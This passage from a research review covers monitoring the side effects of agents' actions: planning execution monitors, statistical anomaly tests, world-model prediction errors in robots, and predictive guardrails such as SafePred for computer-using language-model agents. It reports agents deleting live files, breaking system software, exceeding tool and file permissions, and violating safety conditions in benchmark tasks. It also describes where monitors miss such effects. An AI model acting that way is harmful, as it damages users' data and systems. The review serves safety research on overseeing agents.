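The other four checks miss it in any case. The immediate check looks at the truck's position. The only effect in the model so far is the new position, so eff₁ = {truck at B}. Regression starts from the goal, {truck at F}, removes the fact that the last move adds, and adds the precondition of that move:

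reg₁ = ({truck at F} − {truck at F}) ∪ {truck at B} = {truck at B}.

Goldilocks expectations come out the same. The truck reaches the factory, every guarantee holds, and all three cells are covered in oil.

If the model includes the leak, it predicts all three facts, and none of the five checks flags the oil, just as the expected logins produced no prediction error in the disk example. By definition, informed and Goldilocks expectations then include the oil as something the plan has achieved, so an agent using them keeps checking that the oil is still there. It would even report a discrepancy if a passer-by cleaned cell A.

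Researchers deliberately narrowed what an agent checks after each action. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of an agent that comes across unexpected mud. A check of the complete state flags the mud even if it is nowhere near the agent's route and gives the agent no reason to change its plan. In *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila likewise designed expectations that cover the whole plan without checking the complete state.

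This is an improvement for an agent that only has to reach its goal. But a filter based on relevance to the plan removes the oil behind the truck as well as the mud off the route, even though the truck caused the oil. It keeps only the side effects that interfere with the plan, which a failed task would probably reveal anyway.

### The cost of checking everything

The argument for narrow checks is that checking everything takes time and energy, and that irrelevant discrepancies trigger needless replanning. Researchers have measured both problems in simulations.

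Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, measured sensing by counting each time an agent checked a fact outside its immediate view. In Marsworld, an agent activates beacons and lights fires and flares, all of which can fail or go out after it moves away. In Blockscraft, it builds a ten-block tower while unseen agents add and remove blocks. When an agent believed it had reached its goal, it checked, and continued if it was wrong, so all the agents eventually succeeded. The table gives their average sensing over 1,000 random scenarios, as a percentage of the sensing needed to check everything.

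| What the agent checked | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expectations | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Informed expectations, after every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| Informed expectations, every 5 actions | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Informed expectations, every 20 actions | 7.3% | 8.1% |

On this measure, checking everything takes roughly five to ten times as much effort as checking informed expectations after every action. Using immediate expectations was also inefficient, because agents that used them often believed they had finished when they hadn't, and then had to check the goal again.

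A separate experiment included an agent that rechecked everything it had ever seen. Like the agent with informed expectations, it reached all its goals, but it used far more resources. In Blockscraft it also kept inspecting other agents' towers. Those checks are wasted if the agent's only goal is to finish its own tower, but other agents' towers are among the most important places for a side-effect monitor to look.

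One compromise, which nobody tested in these experiments, is to check the whole state after every twentieth action. This would take about 5% of the effort of checking after every action, but the agent would find the oil late, after the truck had crossed up to 20 cells, and would have to work out which of 20 actions was responsible. The case for checking less often is probably weaker for software, since a program can list the files on a disk far more easily than a robot can drive back to look at a beacon.

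Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality during Execution*, measured how often replanning is unnecessary. They were motivated partly by robot football, where a team observes the field about ten times a second and could reconsider its plan each time. They also showed that PLANEX's checks were a form of regression, and extended the method to test whether a plan is still the best available as well as whether it still works.

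They solved nine problems in which an agent drives between markets to buy goods, then altered one fact or number in the simulated world, which gave 2,574 test cases. Their method showed that the plan was still the best one in 1,785 cases, and replanning led to the same conclusion in another 340. So in about 83% of cases, a new plan would have been no better than the old one. The change made the plan unworkable in only 105 cases. On average, their test was 209 times as fast as replanning.

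These results are a good reason not to replan after every discrepancy, but they don't show that an agent should ignore discrepancies that don't require replanning. It could use regression to decide whether to replan and still record the oil. This would require the extra sensing but not the extra planning.

### Explaining a discrepancy

Once an agent has found a discrepancy, it still needs to know what caused it. In *goal-driven autonomy*, the design that Dannenhauer and colleagues studied, the agent detects a discrepancy, explains it, formulates new goals in response and chooses which goal to pursue. In one example, a naval convoy on a delivery mission meets an unknown vessel and can either turn back or wait while its escorts identify the vessel.

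An agent that detects a side effect could adopt a new goal of repairing the damage. In Klassen and colleagues' example, the truck can clean up to three cells, so if it detected its own leak, it might adopt the goal of cleaning cell A, though someone would first have to give it a reason to prefer clean cells.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) gives a real case of the explanation step. In May 2005, NASA's rover Opportunity was crossing a dune on Mars when its human operators noticed that it wasn't moving as far as they expected. They couldn't fully observe its surroundings, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and planned a way out.

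DiscoverHistory, their algorithm, automates the diagnosis. It keeps a history of the agent's observations and actions, together with the events that it thinks occurred in between. An event here is something that happens automatically when its conditions are met, such as a fuel leak draining a tank. When two entries in the history contradict each other, the algorithm can make three kinds of repair:

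1. It can add an event that would have changed the disputed fact.
2. It can remove an event that the model predicted, and name a condition that must have failed.
3. It can change an assumption about something hidden at the start.

Suppose a rover sets off for the next location but observes that it is still in the same place. The algorithm can remove the predicted move, because a pit must have stopped the rover, and then assume the pit was there from the beginning. Each repair can create new contradictions, so the search continues until none remain. It prefers explanations that need the fewest changes.

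Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent that used the algorithm with one that replanned after surprises without explaining them. Each attempted 25 random problems in two simulated settings with hidden hazards. Explaining surprises raised the share of goals achieved from 65.3% to 78.7% for rovers and from 52.5% to 76.0% for satellites. The improvement came from better forecasts, since an agent that has inferred a pit can plan around it. Similarly, a truck that inferred its own leak would start to predict oil on the next cell.

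The algorithm can only use events in the model. If the truck's model has an event for leaking, one hidden leak can explain a whole trail of oil, so the search would probably select it over a separate spill on every cell. If the model has no event that produces oil, the search fails. The agent then starts a new history from its latest observation, so the oil on cell A becomes part of the starting state and produces no further discrepancies. The agent never learns that it caused the oil.

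Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe *metacognitive expectations*, which could help here. These are expectations about the agent's own reasoning, such as that every discrepancy should lead to an explanation. If a self-driving car with faulty brakes keeps stopping sooner than predicted and can't explain why, the missing explanation suggests that its model is wrong, and the agent can begin to correct it. So far, experts have had to write these expectations by hand.

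### The 2022 proposal

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues first described execution monitoring, in the tradition of PLANEX, as a remedy for plans that don't work as the model predicts. They saw side effects from incomplete goals as another, less studied risk. In a single sentence, they suggested that monitoring side effects during execution "might be worth considering", but they gave no algorithm or experiment.

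Such a monitor might use the methods above as follows. Suppose the truck has reached cell B and its model includes the leak. To list the side effects that have occurred, the monitor compares the observed state with the initial state and leaves out any changes the goal requires. It finds oil on A and B. It also finds that the truck has moved to B, but the rest of the plan will undo that. To list the side effects that might still occur, it projects the remaining actions and finds oil on F.

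The first list doesn't depend on the forecast, so it would include the oil even if the model omitted the leak. In that case, the second list would be empty until the agent corrected its model. Because the first list starts from the initial state, it would also include oil from any other truck that had passed, unless the monitor estimated what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

An agent also learns little about harm from a list of changes. In one of Klassen and colleagues' experiments, a planner that minimised the number of changed facts reduced the truck's side effects from 17 to 13 but protected none of the animals' goals. The planner that considered those goals took 38 seconds to find its plan, instead of half a second.

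Researchers can't rely on the standard planning benchmarks to test a monitor like this because, as Klassen and colleagues point out, those benchmarks assume that the model represents everything relevant and that the goal includes everything anyone wants. A truck that reaches the factory solves the problem even if it leaks oil along the way. Klassen and colleagues called for safety benchmarks for symbolic planning, similar to those that already existed for reinforcement learning.

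## When does a prediction error count as an anomaly?

Planning agents mostly check facts, which either match the forecast or don't. But sensors and software tools often report numbers, and a numerical forecast is almost never exactly right. An agent that expects a deletion to free 10 GB may find that it freed 10.1 GB because a temporary file had grown. If the agent investigated every difference of this size, it would have little time for its task. It needs a rule for deciding which prediction errors are anomalies, meaning departures from the normal pattern, and which are noise.

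### Thresholds and cumulative sums

Control engineers developed such rules to find faults in machines. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* describes the classical approach of checking whether a measured output passes a limit or follows a suspicious trend. These checks give little insight into the process and usually can't identify the fault. A limit check on a disk, for example, might raise an alarm when the disk is nearly full, but it would ignore a deletion that freed 14 GB instead of the predicted 10 GB.

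Engineers therefore added a model that predicts the outputs from the inputs, and monitored the difference between the predicted and observed outputs. They call this prediction error a residual. *Residual Generation for Fault Diagnosis* (Frisk, 2001) describes residuals as a fundamental part of many diagnosis methods. These methods aim to alert an operator to a fault and identify the components that may have caused it.

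The simplest rule compares each error with the errors that occur in normal operation. If those have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ (a measure of their usual spread), the agent computes

*z* = (*e* − μ)/σ

and raises an alarm if *z* is above some threshold or equally far below zero. If normal errors follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3, about one normal check in 370 raises a false alarm. Suppose the disk agent's earlier forecasts were right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 GB. The extra 4 GB then gives *z* = 4 and an alarm. If the standard deviation was 2 GB, the same 4 GB gives *z* = 2 and no alarm.

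This rule misses small errors that persist. A cumulative-sum test catches them by adding them up. The manual of the statistics program JMP gives the sum for errors above the forecast as

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting *k*, by default half the shift to be detected, keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. A second sum, with −*z* in place of *z*, detects observed values below the forecast.

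Suppose the agent deletes a cache every night, and each deletion frees one standard deviation more disk space than predicted. Since *z* is always 1, a threshold of 3 never raises an alarm. With *k* = 0.5, the cumulative sum grows by 0.5 a night and raises an alarm when it passes *h* = 5 on the eleventh night, after ten excessive deletions have gone unflagged. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 checks between false alarms for these settings. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) recommends the method mainly for gradual shifts.

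### Monitoring a world model's errors

A learned world model makes the same kind of test possible where nobody has written down equations for the system. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, some agents train mostly on the predictions of a world model, and engineers usually discard the model afterwards. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept it running. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and a way of acting at the same time. At every step, the model predicted the next 16 observations. Once those 16 steps had passed, the researchers computed the mean absolute error,

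*e*ₜ = (|predictedₜ₊₁ − observedₜ₊₁| + … + |predictedₜ₊₁₆ − observedₜ₊₁₆|)/16,

and averaged it over the variables that the agent observed. They then changed something in the middle of a run.

In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally, with a prediction error of 2 or less, until the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The figure dropped to its knees and kept trying to stand up, and the error rose with each fall. In another simulation, a robot arm held a ball in place with an error of about 0.4. When the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow, the same command turned the joint further than before, and the error rose to about 1.0.

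They also tested a 600-gram quadcopter that flew around the corners of a square. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force struck the quadcopter, then briefly rose above 0.5. They repeated the test on a real quadcopter, which they hit with a broomstick. The blow again produced a clear peak in the error, although the normal errors were larger and more variable than in simulation.

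The robot arm also shows why a single fixed threshold may not work. Earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up the ball as usual, the error had peaked at about 1.5. Any threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would have raised a false alarm during the pickup. The range of error that counts as normal therefore has to depend on what the agent is doing.

The experimenters made all of these changes, so the results only indirectly support using world models to detect side effects. The elbow test comes closest to direct support, because the agent's own commands began to have effects that its model did not predict. An agent with such an alarm would still have to work out whether its action caused the change, for example by estimating what would have happened under the null action.

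### What an average hides

In some of Domberg and Schildbach's tests, the average error did not stand out from the noise, even though individual variables had often clearly departed from the forecast. Some simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose an agent tracks 100 variables whose absolute errors normally average 0.8. If one error jumps to 5, the average becomes

(99 × 0.8 + 5)/100 = 0.842.

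If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this average normally varies by about 0.06 from one check to the next, so a rise of 0.04 would go unnoticed. But an error of 5 in the variable itself is five standard deviations from normal.

The same problem occurred with a real model car in a later study, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026). With socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, the car sometimes slipped and spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning had a clear peak, but the average error barely changed.

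Checking every variable separately would solve this problem but create more false alarms. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations on each of 100 independent variables, about 24% of normal checks would raise at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to about 3.9 would reduce this to 1%. The agent would still detect an error of 5 standard deviations but miss one of 3.5. Separate checks may also miss changes like stronger gravity, which can cause small errors in many variables at once.

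A compromise is to divide each error by its variable's usual spread before combining them. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining errors on a robotic crane. Their data covered 80 normal runs and 160 in which something struck the load or a motor lost some or all of its speed. They scored detectors by average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds; a perfect detector scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17. With accurate sensors, dividing by the usual spread raised the score from 0.83 to 0.92. Also accounting for how variables normally change together added little.

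For side effects, large errors in single variables probably matter more. A deleted file, for example, is one change among thousands of files that stay the same.

### Using errors to correct the model

In the 2026 study, Domberg and Schildbach also used the alarm to start relearning. Their system keeps a rolling mean and standard deviation for the average observation error and for the reward prediction error. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the system starts retraining the world model and the agent's behaviour while the robot keeps moving.

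In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the researchers cut the speed of the three motors in one hind leg to a third. The robot stumbled and sometimes fell, but after an average of about four minutes it walked steadily again. In another run, the retraining never settled and the system ended it. The model car had learned to drive in simulation and crashed when they first moved it to a real track, but its driving became stable after about eight minutes.

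A robot can look for the situations in which its model fails and correct the model there, instead of retraining everything. *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes* (Mendoza, Veloso and Simmons, 2015) describes a monitor that searches a robot's past experience for groups of similar situations in which outcomes differed significantly from the predictions. It then suggests a correction to the model for those situations. The paper demonstrates the monitor in robot football, where it looked for unforeseen ways opponents affected the interception of passes.

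This approach could suit side effects that occur only under certain conditions. The coding agent deleted live files because the test copy contained Windows junctions. A monitor with records of many deletions might discover that large prediction errors occur only in folders with junctions, although a single such deletion can do too much damage.

The robot system in *EMPIRIC* (2026) lists the expected outcomes of each step and checks them afterwards. Because its beliefs about the world are uncertain, it treats an outcome as unmet if the outcome is more likely false than true. For example, if the robot lifts two blocks that it believes it has glued together and they separate, its model of the glue must be wrong. When an outcome is unmet, the system stops before it tries to learn. It can then change the plan, gather more information, adjust its beliefs about quantities in the model, or rewrite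 the program that simulates the world. Rewriting the program could in principle add an effect that the model had no way to represent.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Recent robot studies report how many failures a detector finds and how often it raises a false alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of alarm on surgical tasks such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Some tasks were simulated, and others used a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. The test covered 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The table gives results for the robot's wrist camera. All four alarms used the same type of world model, but the third did not receive the robot's commands.

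| What the alarm measured | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a single predicted outcome | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| The model's uncertainty about the outcome | 4.1% | 0% |
| How unusual the outcome was, ignoring the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| How unusual the outcome was, given the commands | 95.6% | 2.5% |

The first alarm is the ordinary prediction error, which Huang and colleagues suggest may penalise acceptable outcomes that differ from the prediction. If a robot arm normally passes a post 10 cm to the left or right, equally often, a model that minimises its average squared error will predict a path straight through the post. Every successful run then has an error of 10 cm, while a collision with the post has an error of almost zero.

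The best alarm avoids this by modelling the whole range of normal outcomes. Its model learns to turn random noise into outcomes that could plausibly follow from the robot's observations and commands. To score an actual outcome, the alarm runs the model backwards and measures how far the result lies from the centre of the noise. A large distance means the model would rarely produce such an outcome.

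The commands added 12 percentage points to the detection rate, so most of the detections didn't depend on knowing what the robot had tried to do. Observations alone may be enough to detect a failure, but not to attribute it to the robot. The results also depended heavily on the camera. The same method detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace.

The researchers recorded 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score among them. A new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that threshold, so the expected false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Researchers can choose what false-alarm rate to accept. *Foresight* (2026), which applies a related rule to long robot tasks, set the rate at 2% on two sets of simulated tasks, 10% on a real robot and 20% on household tasks.

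Another way to reduce false alarms is to ignore changes that are brief or irrelevant. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, did this for two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup in a rack. Their monitor predicts how each patch of the camera image should change, and should raise an alarm only if something stays in the arm's path. They built it up in stages and tested it on 400 short recordings:

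| Version of the monitor | False alarms: clutter outside the path | False alarms: brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual change | 12% | 97% | 98% |
| Only changes in the arm's path | 4% | 91% | 97% |
| Also predicts normal changes | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| Also filters out the robot's own motion and requires the change to last | 4% | 7% | 97% |

These filters are suited to deciding when a robot should stop, but they could hide side effects. The monitor discounts changes around the arm, the gripper and any object the robot holds, where many of the robot's unintended effects would appear. Like the relevance filters in planning, it also ignores damage outside the area the robot needs next.

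Setting a threshold is harder if nobody knows what an anomaly will look like. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing one by hand. Their method compares the model's full estimate of the current state, which uses both the history and the latest image, with estimates that leave out one or both. If *D* measures how far each partial estimate is from the full one, the method treats the situation as normal when

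*D*(history only) ≤ *D*(neither) − *D*(image only).

When the world changes, the history no longer predicts the present well, so the left side grows and the condition fails. In video games and simulated robot tasks, this rule had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. An older method that applied cumulative sums to prediction errors had average false-alarm rates of 27.5% on the robot tasks and 30.8% on Atari games, even after tuning. Its settings depended on the expected size of the change, which an agent looking for unforeseen effects doesn't know.

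### When real side effects are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if side effects are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 have an unforeseen side effect. A detector that finds 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other actions gives:

- 10 × 0.90 = 9 real alarms
- 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms

Only 9 of about 109 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

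The rates from the surgical study can't directly replace the ones in this example. The study's test contained four times as many failures as successes, whereas ordinary work would presumably contain far fewer failures. Its 2.5% false-alarm rate also applied to whole runs, each with many checks, so the rate per check must have been lower.

Requiring two different signals before counting an error as an anomaly can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that predicts a failure only if the robot's observations are unusual and its choice of actions is unusually uncertain. This produced fewer false alarms than accepting either signal, and the method still predicted 91% of failures. If two detectors with the rates in the example made independent mistakes, they would both flag about 8 real side effects and 1 false one. In practice,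 two signals from the same agent often fail together, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Requiring both signals also misses more side effects, and the paper recommends accepting either signal where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items.

### Errors that no amount of learning removes

Some outcomes are random, at least from the agent's point of view. If another program on the server clears between 2 GB and 6 GB of logs each night, the disk agent's forecasts will keep missing by a gigabyte or two, no matter how much data it learns from.

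If a model predicts its own uncertainty, a monitor can give less weight to errors made when the model is unsure. Beddow and colleagues do this by dividing each error by the standard deviation that their model predicts for that moment. This improved average precision from 0.55 to 0.59 with noisy camera data and from 0.88 to 0.90 with accurate sensors. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the world model has finished learning, then subtracts this estimate from the current error. The method is meant to direct an agent's exploration towards things it can still learn, but a monitor could use the same subtraction to discount errors it should always expect.

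Either correction can also hide a side effect. If the agent expects the disk forecast to be off by up to 4 GB, the loss of 4 GB of a colleague's data will look like ordinary error. To detect the loss, the agent would need other evidence, such as deletion records.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's uncertainty alone can reliably detect failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports that uncertainty reliably distinguished failures from normal runs of a two-armed robot. In the surgical study, uncertainty detected only 4.1% of failures, perhaps partly because it was estimated from 16 sampled outcomes instead of being predicted directly by the model. Huang and colleagues object to the approach in general because uncertainty describes the forecast without assessing what happened.

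### Effects the agent doesn't see, or sees too late

Even when an effect is visible, poor sensors can make the error harder to detect. When Beddow and colleagues replaced accurate measurements of the crane with estimates from cameras, detectors that relied only on prediction error lost a mean of 44% of their average precision. Their full method also estimates hidden properties, such as the strength of each motor, and its average precision fell less, from 0.93 to 0.77. It also identified the faulty motor 88% of the time with camera data, but this required the researchers to decide in advance which properties might change.

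Sometimes the agent never encounters the change. In experiments in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), deadly lava became safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut, but an agent based on an earlier version of Dreamer never found it. An agent that avoids lava cannot observe that its prediction about the lava is wrong. Similarly, an agent that has emptied a colleague's folder will not find out if it never opens the folder.

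The opposite mistake is to flag something normal because the agent has not seen it before. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent that always went through a door from left to right, so it had almost no experience of the other side. When they disabled the goal, the detector often reacted to the back of the door rather than to the disabled goal. Its accuracy was 49%, but rose to 91% after they trained the agent from both sides.

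Slow effects cause a different problem, because most of these monitors compare forecasts over only a few steps or seconds. DreamerV3's 16-step forecast would end long before a colleague's job failed the next day. A longer forecast would cover more effects, but its errors would usually grow with time and widen the normal spread. A cumulative sum can't detect these delayed effects sooner, since it adds up errors that are already visible. The disk agent could probably do better by saving specific forecasts, such as "tomorrow's jobs will finish", and checking them when they come due.

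### Faults that become normal

If a model keeps learning, it eventually learns to predict any regular fault, and the fault stops triggering an alarm. People adapt similarly, coming to feel responsible for an effect that always arrives late. Domberg and Schildbach's system retrains its model deliberately so that a robot can work despite a damaged leg. It excludes data from before the change, which may no longer be accurate. But if the change were a side effect, such as an oil leak that began during the task, the retrained model would treat the leak as normal, and its retraining data would include no examples of driving without one.

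A rolling mean can hide a gradual fault even if the model is not retrained. Suppose the error rises steadily by *R* over the whole period that the mean covers. The latest error is then *R*/2 above the mean, and the standard deviation of the errors is *R*/√12. This puts the latest error √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the mean. Once such a rise fills the whole period, it stays below a threshold of three standard deviations however steep it is, unless noise pushes it over.

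The remedy is a reference that doesn't adapt. Beddow and colleagues compared two versions of their crane monitor that used only prediction errors. One predicted how a healthy crane would move, while the other predicted from a continually updated estimate of the crane's condition. The healthy reference scored 0.90 with accurate sensors and 0.59 with camera data, while the updating one scored 0.81 and 0.50. When a motor is weak, the updated estimate partly accounts for the weakness, which makes the prediction error smaller.

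Zhou and colleagues solve the same problem by changing the monitor's memory. Where the image changes unexpectedly and the robot's own motion doesn't explain the change, the monitor stores its prediction instead of the observation. An obstacle that stays in place therefore remains unexpected.

A frozen reference becomes outdated when the world changes for legitimate reasons. Beddow and colleagues warn that moving a robot to new terrain could cause false alarms, and suggest updating the reference from time to time. Each update could add an undetected fault to the reference, so someone would have to check for faults first. An agent could also use a learning model to choose actions and a frozen one to detect side effects. This would take more computation, and the frozen model would still raise alarms after every software upgrade.

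### Errors and harm

None of these methods measures harm. *MAIA* (2026), which predicts anomalies when a robot handles objects, defines an anomaly as a local departure from how the interaction should develop, and distinguishes this from failure of the task. The two-armed robot study warns that a change in background colour might set off its alarm. A blow from a broomstick clearly disturbed the real quadcopter's flight, but its reward error fell slightly. For reasons like these, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, holds that prediction accuracy alone does not establish relevance to safety.

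One way to make prediction errors more informative is to teach the detector to recognize known failures. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection robot that sorts its results into successes, known failures and unknown anomalies, so that it can respond differently to each. A side effect that nobody foresaw would at best be classed as an unknown anomaly, which indicates only that something unusual has happened.

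Domberg and Schildbach suggest giving more weight to errors in variables that are important for safety. For a car, a sideways error should count for more than an error along the road, which the driver can correct more easily. Similarly, for the disk agent, errors involving a colleague's files would count for more than errors involving a cache, though somebody would have to set the weights.

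## Can language-model agents predict what their actions will do?

Hand-written rules, or a model trained on one robot, can predict the effects of that robot's actions. An agent on an ordinary computer may encounter hundreds of programs, and nobody has written rules for all of them. Language models are trained on manuals, code and error reports for many of those programs, so researchers have begun to use them as world models.

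The agent's software gives the language model a description of the current screen or system and the agent's proposed action, then prompts it to predict what will happen. The description is often an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on the screen. The model may give its prediction in words or as code that draws the next screen. For the disk agent, it might predict that the cache folder will be empty, that free space will rise by about 10 GB and that some users will have to log in again.

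Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) stress in *SafePred* that predicting the state an action will lead to is not the same as predicting a risk, because someone has to supply the rules that determine whether an outcome is acceptable.

### Before and after the action

Predicting an action's effects makes it possible to stop the action before it does harm. In the junctions case, a check afterwards would have revealed the loss too late to save the files.

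A forecast can also catch side effects that the model foresees, such as the logins in the disk example. These effects produce no prediction error, and comparing the result with the request would not reveal them until the users had lost their sessions. Effects that the model doesn't foresee can come to light only through observation.

Many guardrails judge a proposed action from the current state without explicitly predicting its consequences, and they have trouble with side effects. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) includes 45 computer tasks with harmless instructions in which a careless agent could damage something else. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all 45 tasks but violated a safety condition in 17 of them. The best guardrail reduced this to 15. It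 had classified 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test, but only 50% of those taken from these 45 tasks.

### SafePred

SafePred is a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to set up a Python project and changes the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project now runs, but other software that depended on the old version breaks, and repairing it may mean reinstalling the system. SafePred tries to predict such delayed effects as follows:

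1. Before the task, a language model turns safety documents into a list of policies. The list also includes a general policy that every action should serve the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives the accessibility tree, the proposed action, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It describes the immediate change on the screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task.
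4. The world model names any policies that this outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent acts. Otherwise the world model explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues made the longer-term forecast a short summary because errors build up when the future is simulated step by step. In one case, the world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password" when the computer asked for an administrator's password, which could have left it in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the password.

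The tests of SafePred used two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or encounter a malicious instruction. WASP has malicious instructions hidden in GitHub and Reddit pages. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies and the percentage it completed.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
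|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety instructions | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard, which makes no forecast | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

These are large improvements, but most of them say little about side effects. The WASP tasks test resistance to attack, and Chen and colleagues class all of their risks as immediate. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involve delayed risks, and the unguarded agent already complied in 41 of those. SafePred complied in all 44, so the evidence that it prevents delayed harm comes down to three tasks. Its other published rates imply that it completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. (The paper prints 35% for these tasks, which repeats the figure for the whole benchmark.)

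SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the time tasks took. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another predictive guardrail, objects to the overhead of asking a language model to look ahead before every action.

### Advice compared with blocking

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether the forecasts themselves produce the improvement. They ran four agents under three conditions: with no forecasts, with forecasts the agent could request and could ignore, and with a guardrail modelled on SafePred that checked each proposed action and blocked those it rated too risky.

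The next table shows the results for digital workflows such as filing reports and making bookings. Safety adherence and task completion are both scored from 0 to 100. Safety adherence falls when the agent goes beyond its permissions for tools, files or information, and task completion includes credit for partly finished tasks.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
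|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Blocking made all four agents safer here, though GLM-5.3-Flash's completion fell by 8 points while its safety rose by 10. Advice made two of the agents less safe. In simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it for the other three agents.

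Blocking also used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without forecasts on the digital workflows (about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000) and 3.15 times as many on the household tasks.

A separate test of SafePred gave a weaker result than the original. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, ran it on websites that try to trick users into buying extras or sharing data. SafePred helped the agent finish more tasks but made little difference to how often the tricks worked. On the benchmark TrickyArena, with one trick per task, the trick worked in 28.4% of runs with SafePred and 29.5% without it, while SafePred raised task completion from 80.7% to 86.4%. On another benchmark, WebDecept, tricks worked in 38.1% of runs with SafePred and 37.5% without it, and SafePred raised completion from 47.6% to 58.1%.

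### Are the forecasts too poor?

Predictive guardrails might work poorly because their world models miss too many risks. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs, asking each whether the proposed action was risky and whether later actions would be. The models forecast up to six actions ahead in digital workflows and up to three in household tasks.

Overall accuracy hid many missed risks. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a model flags three of those and nothing else. It is right about 93 actions, so its accuracy is 93%, but its *recall*, the share of real risks that it finds, is only 30%. In the study, several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly stable. With Qwen3.5-27B on digital workflows, recall was lower for every later action than for the first, whichever policies and prediction method the researchers used.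 But some models' recall recovered for actions further ahead, and the recall of Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, held comparatively steady when the model judged each later action directly.

The longer forecasts were hard partly because the model had to guess both what the agent would do next and what would result. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model predicts the delayed effects of a single action, such as a colleague's job failing the day after a deletion.

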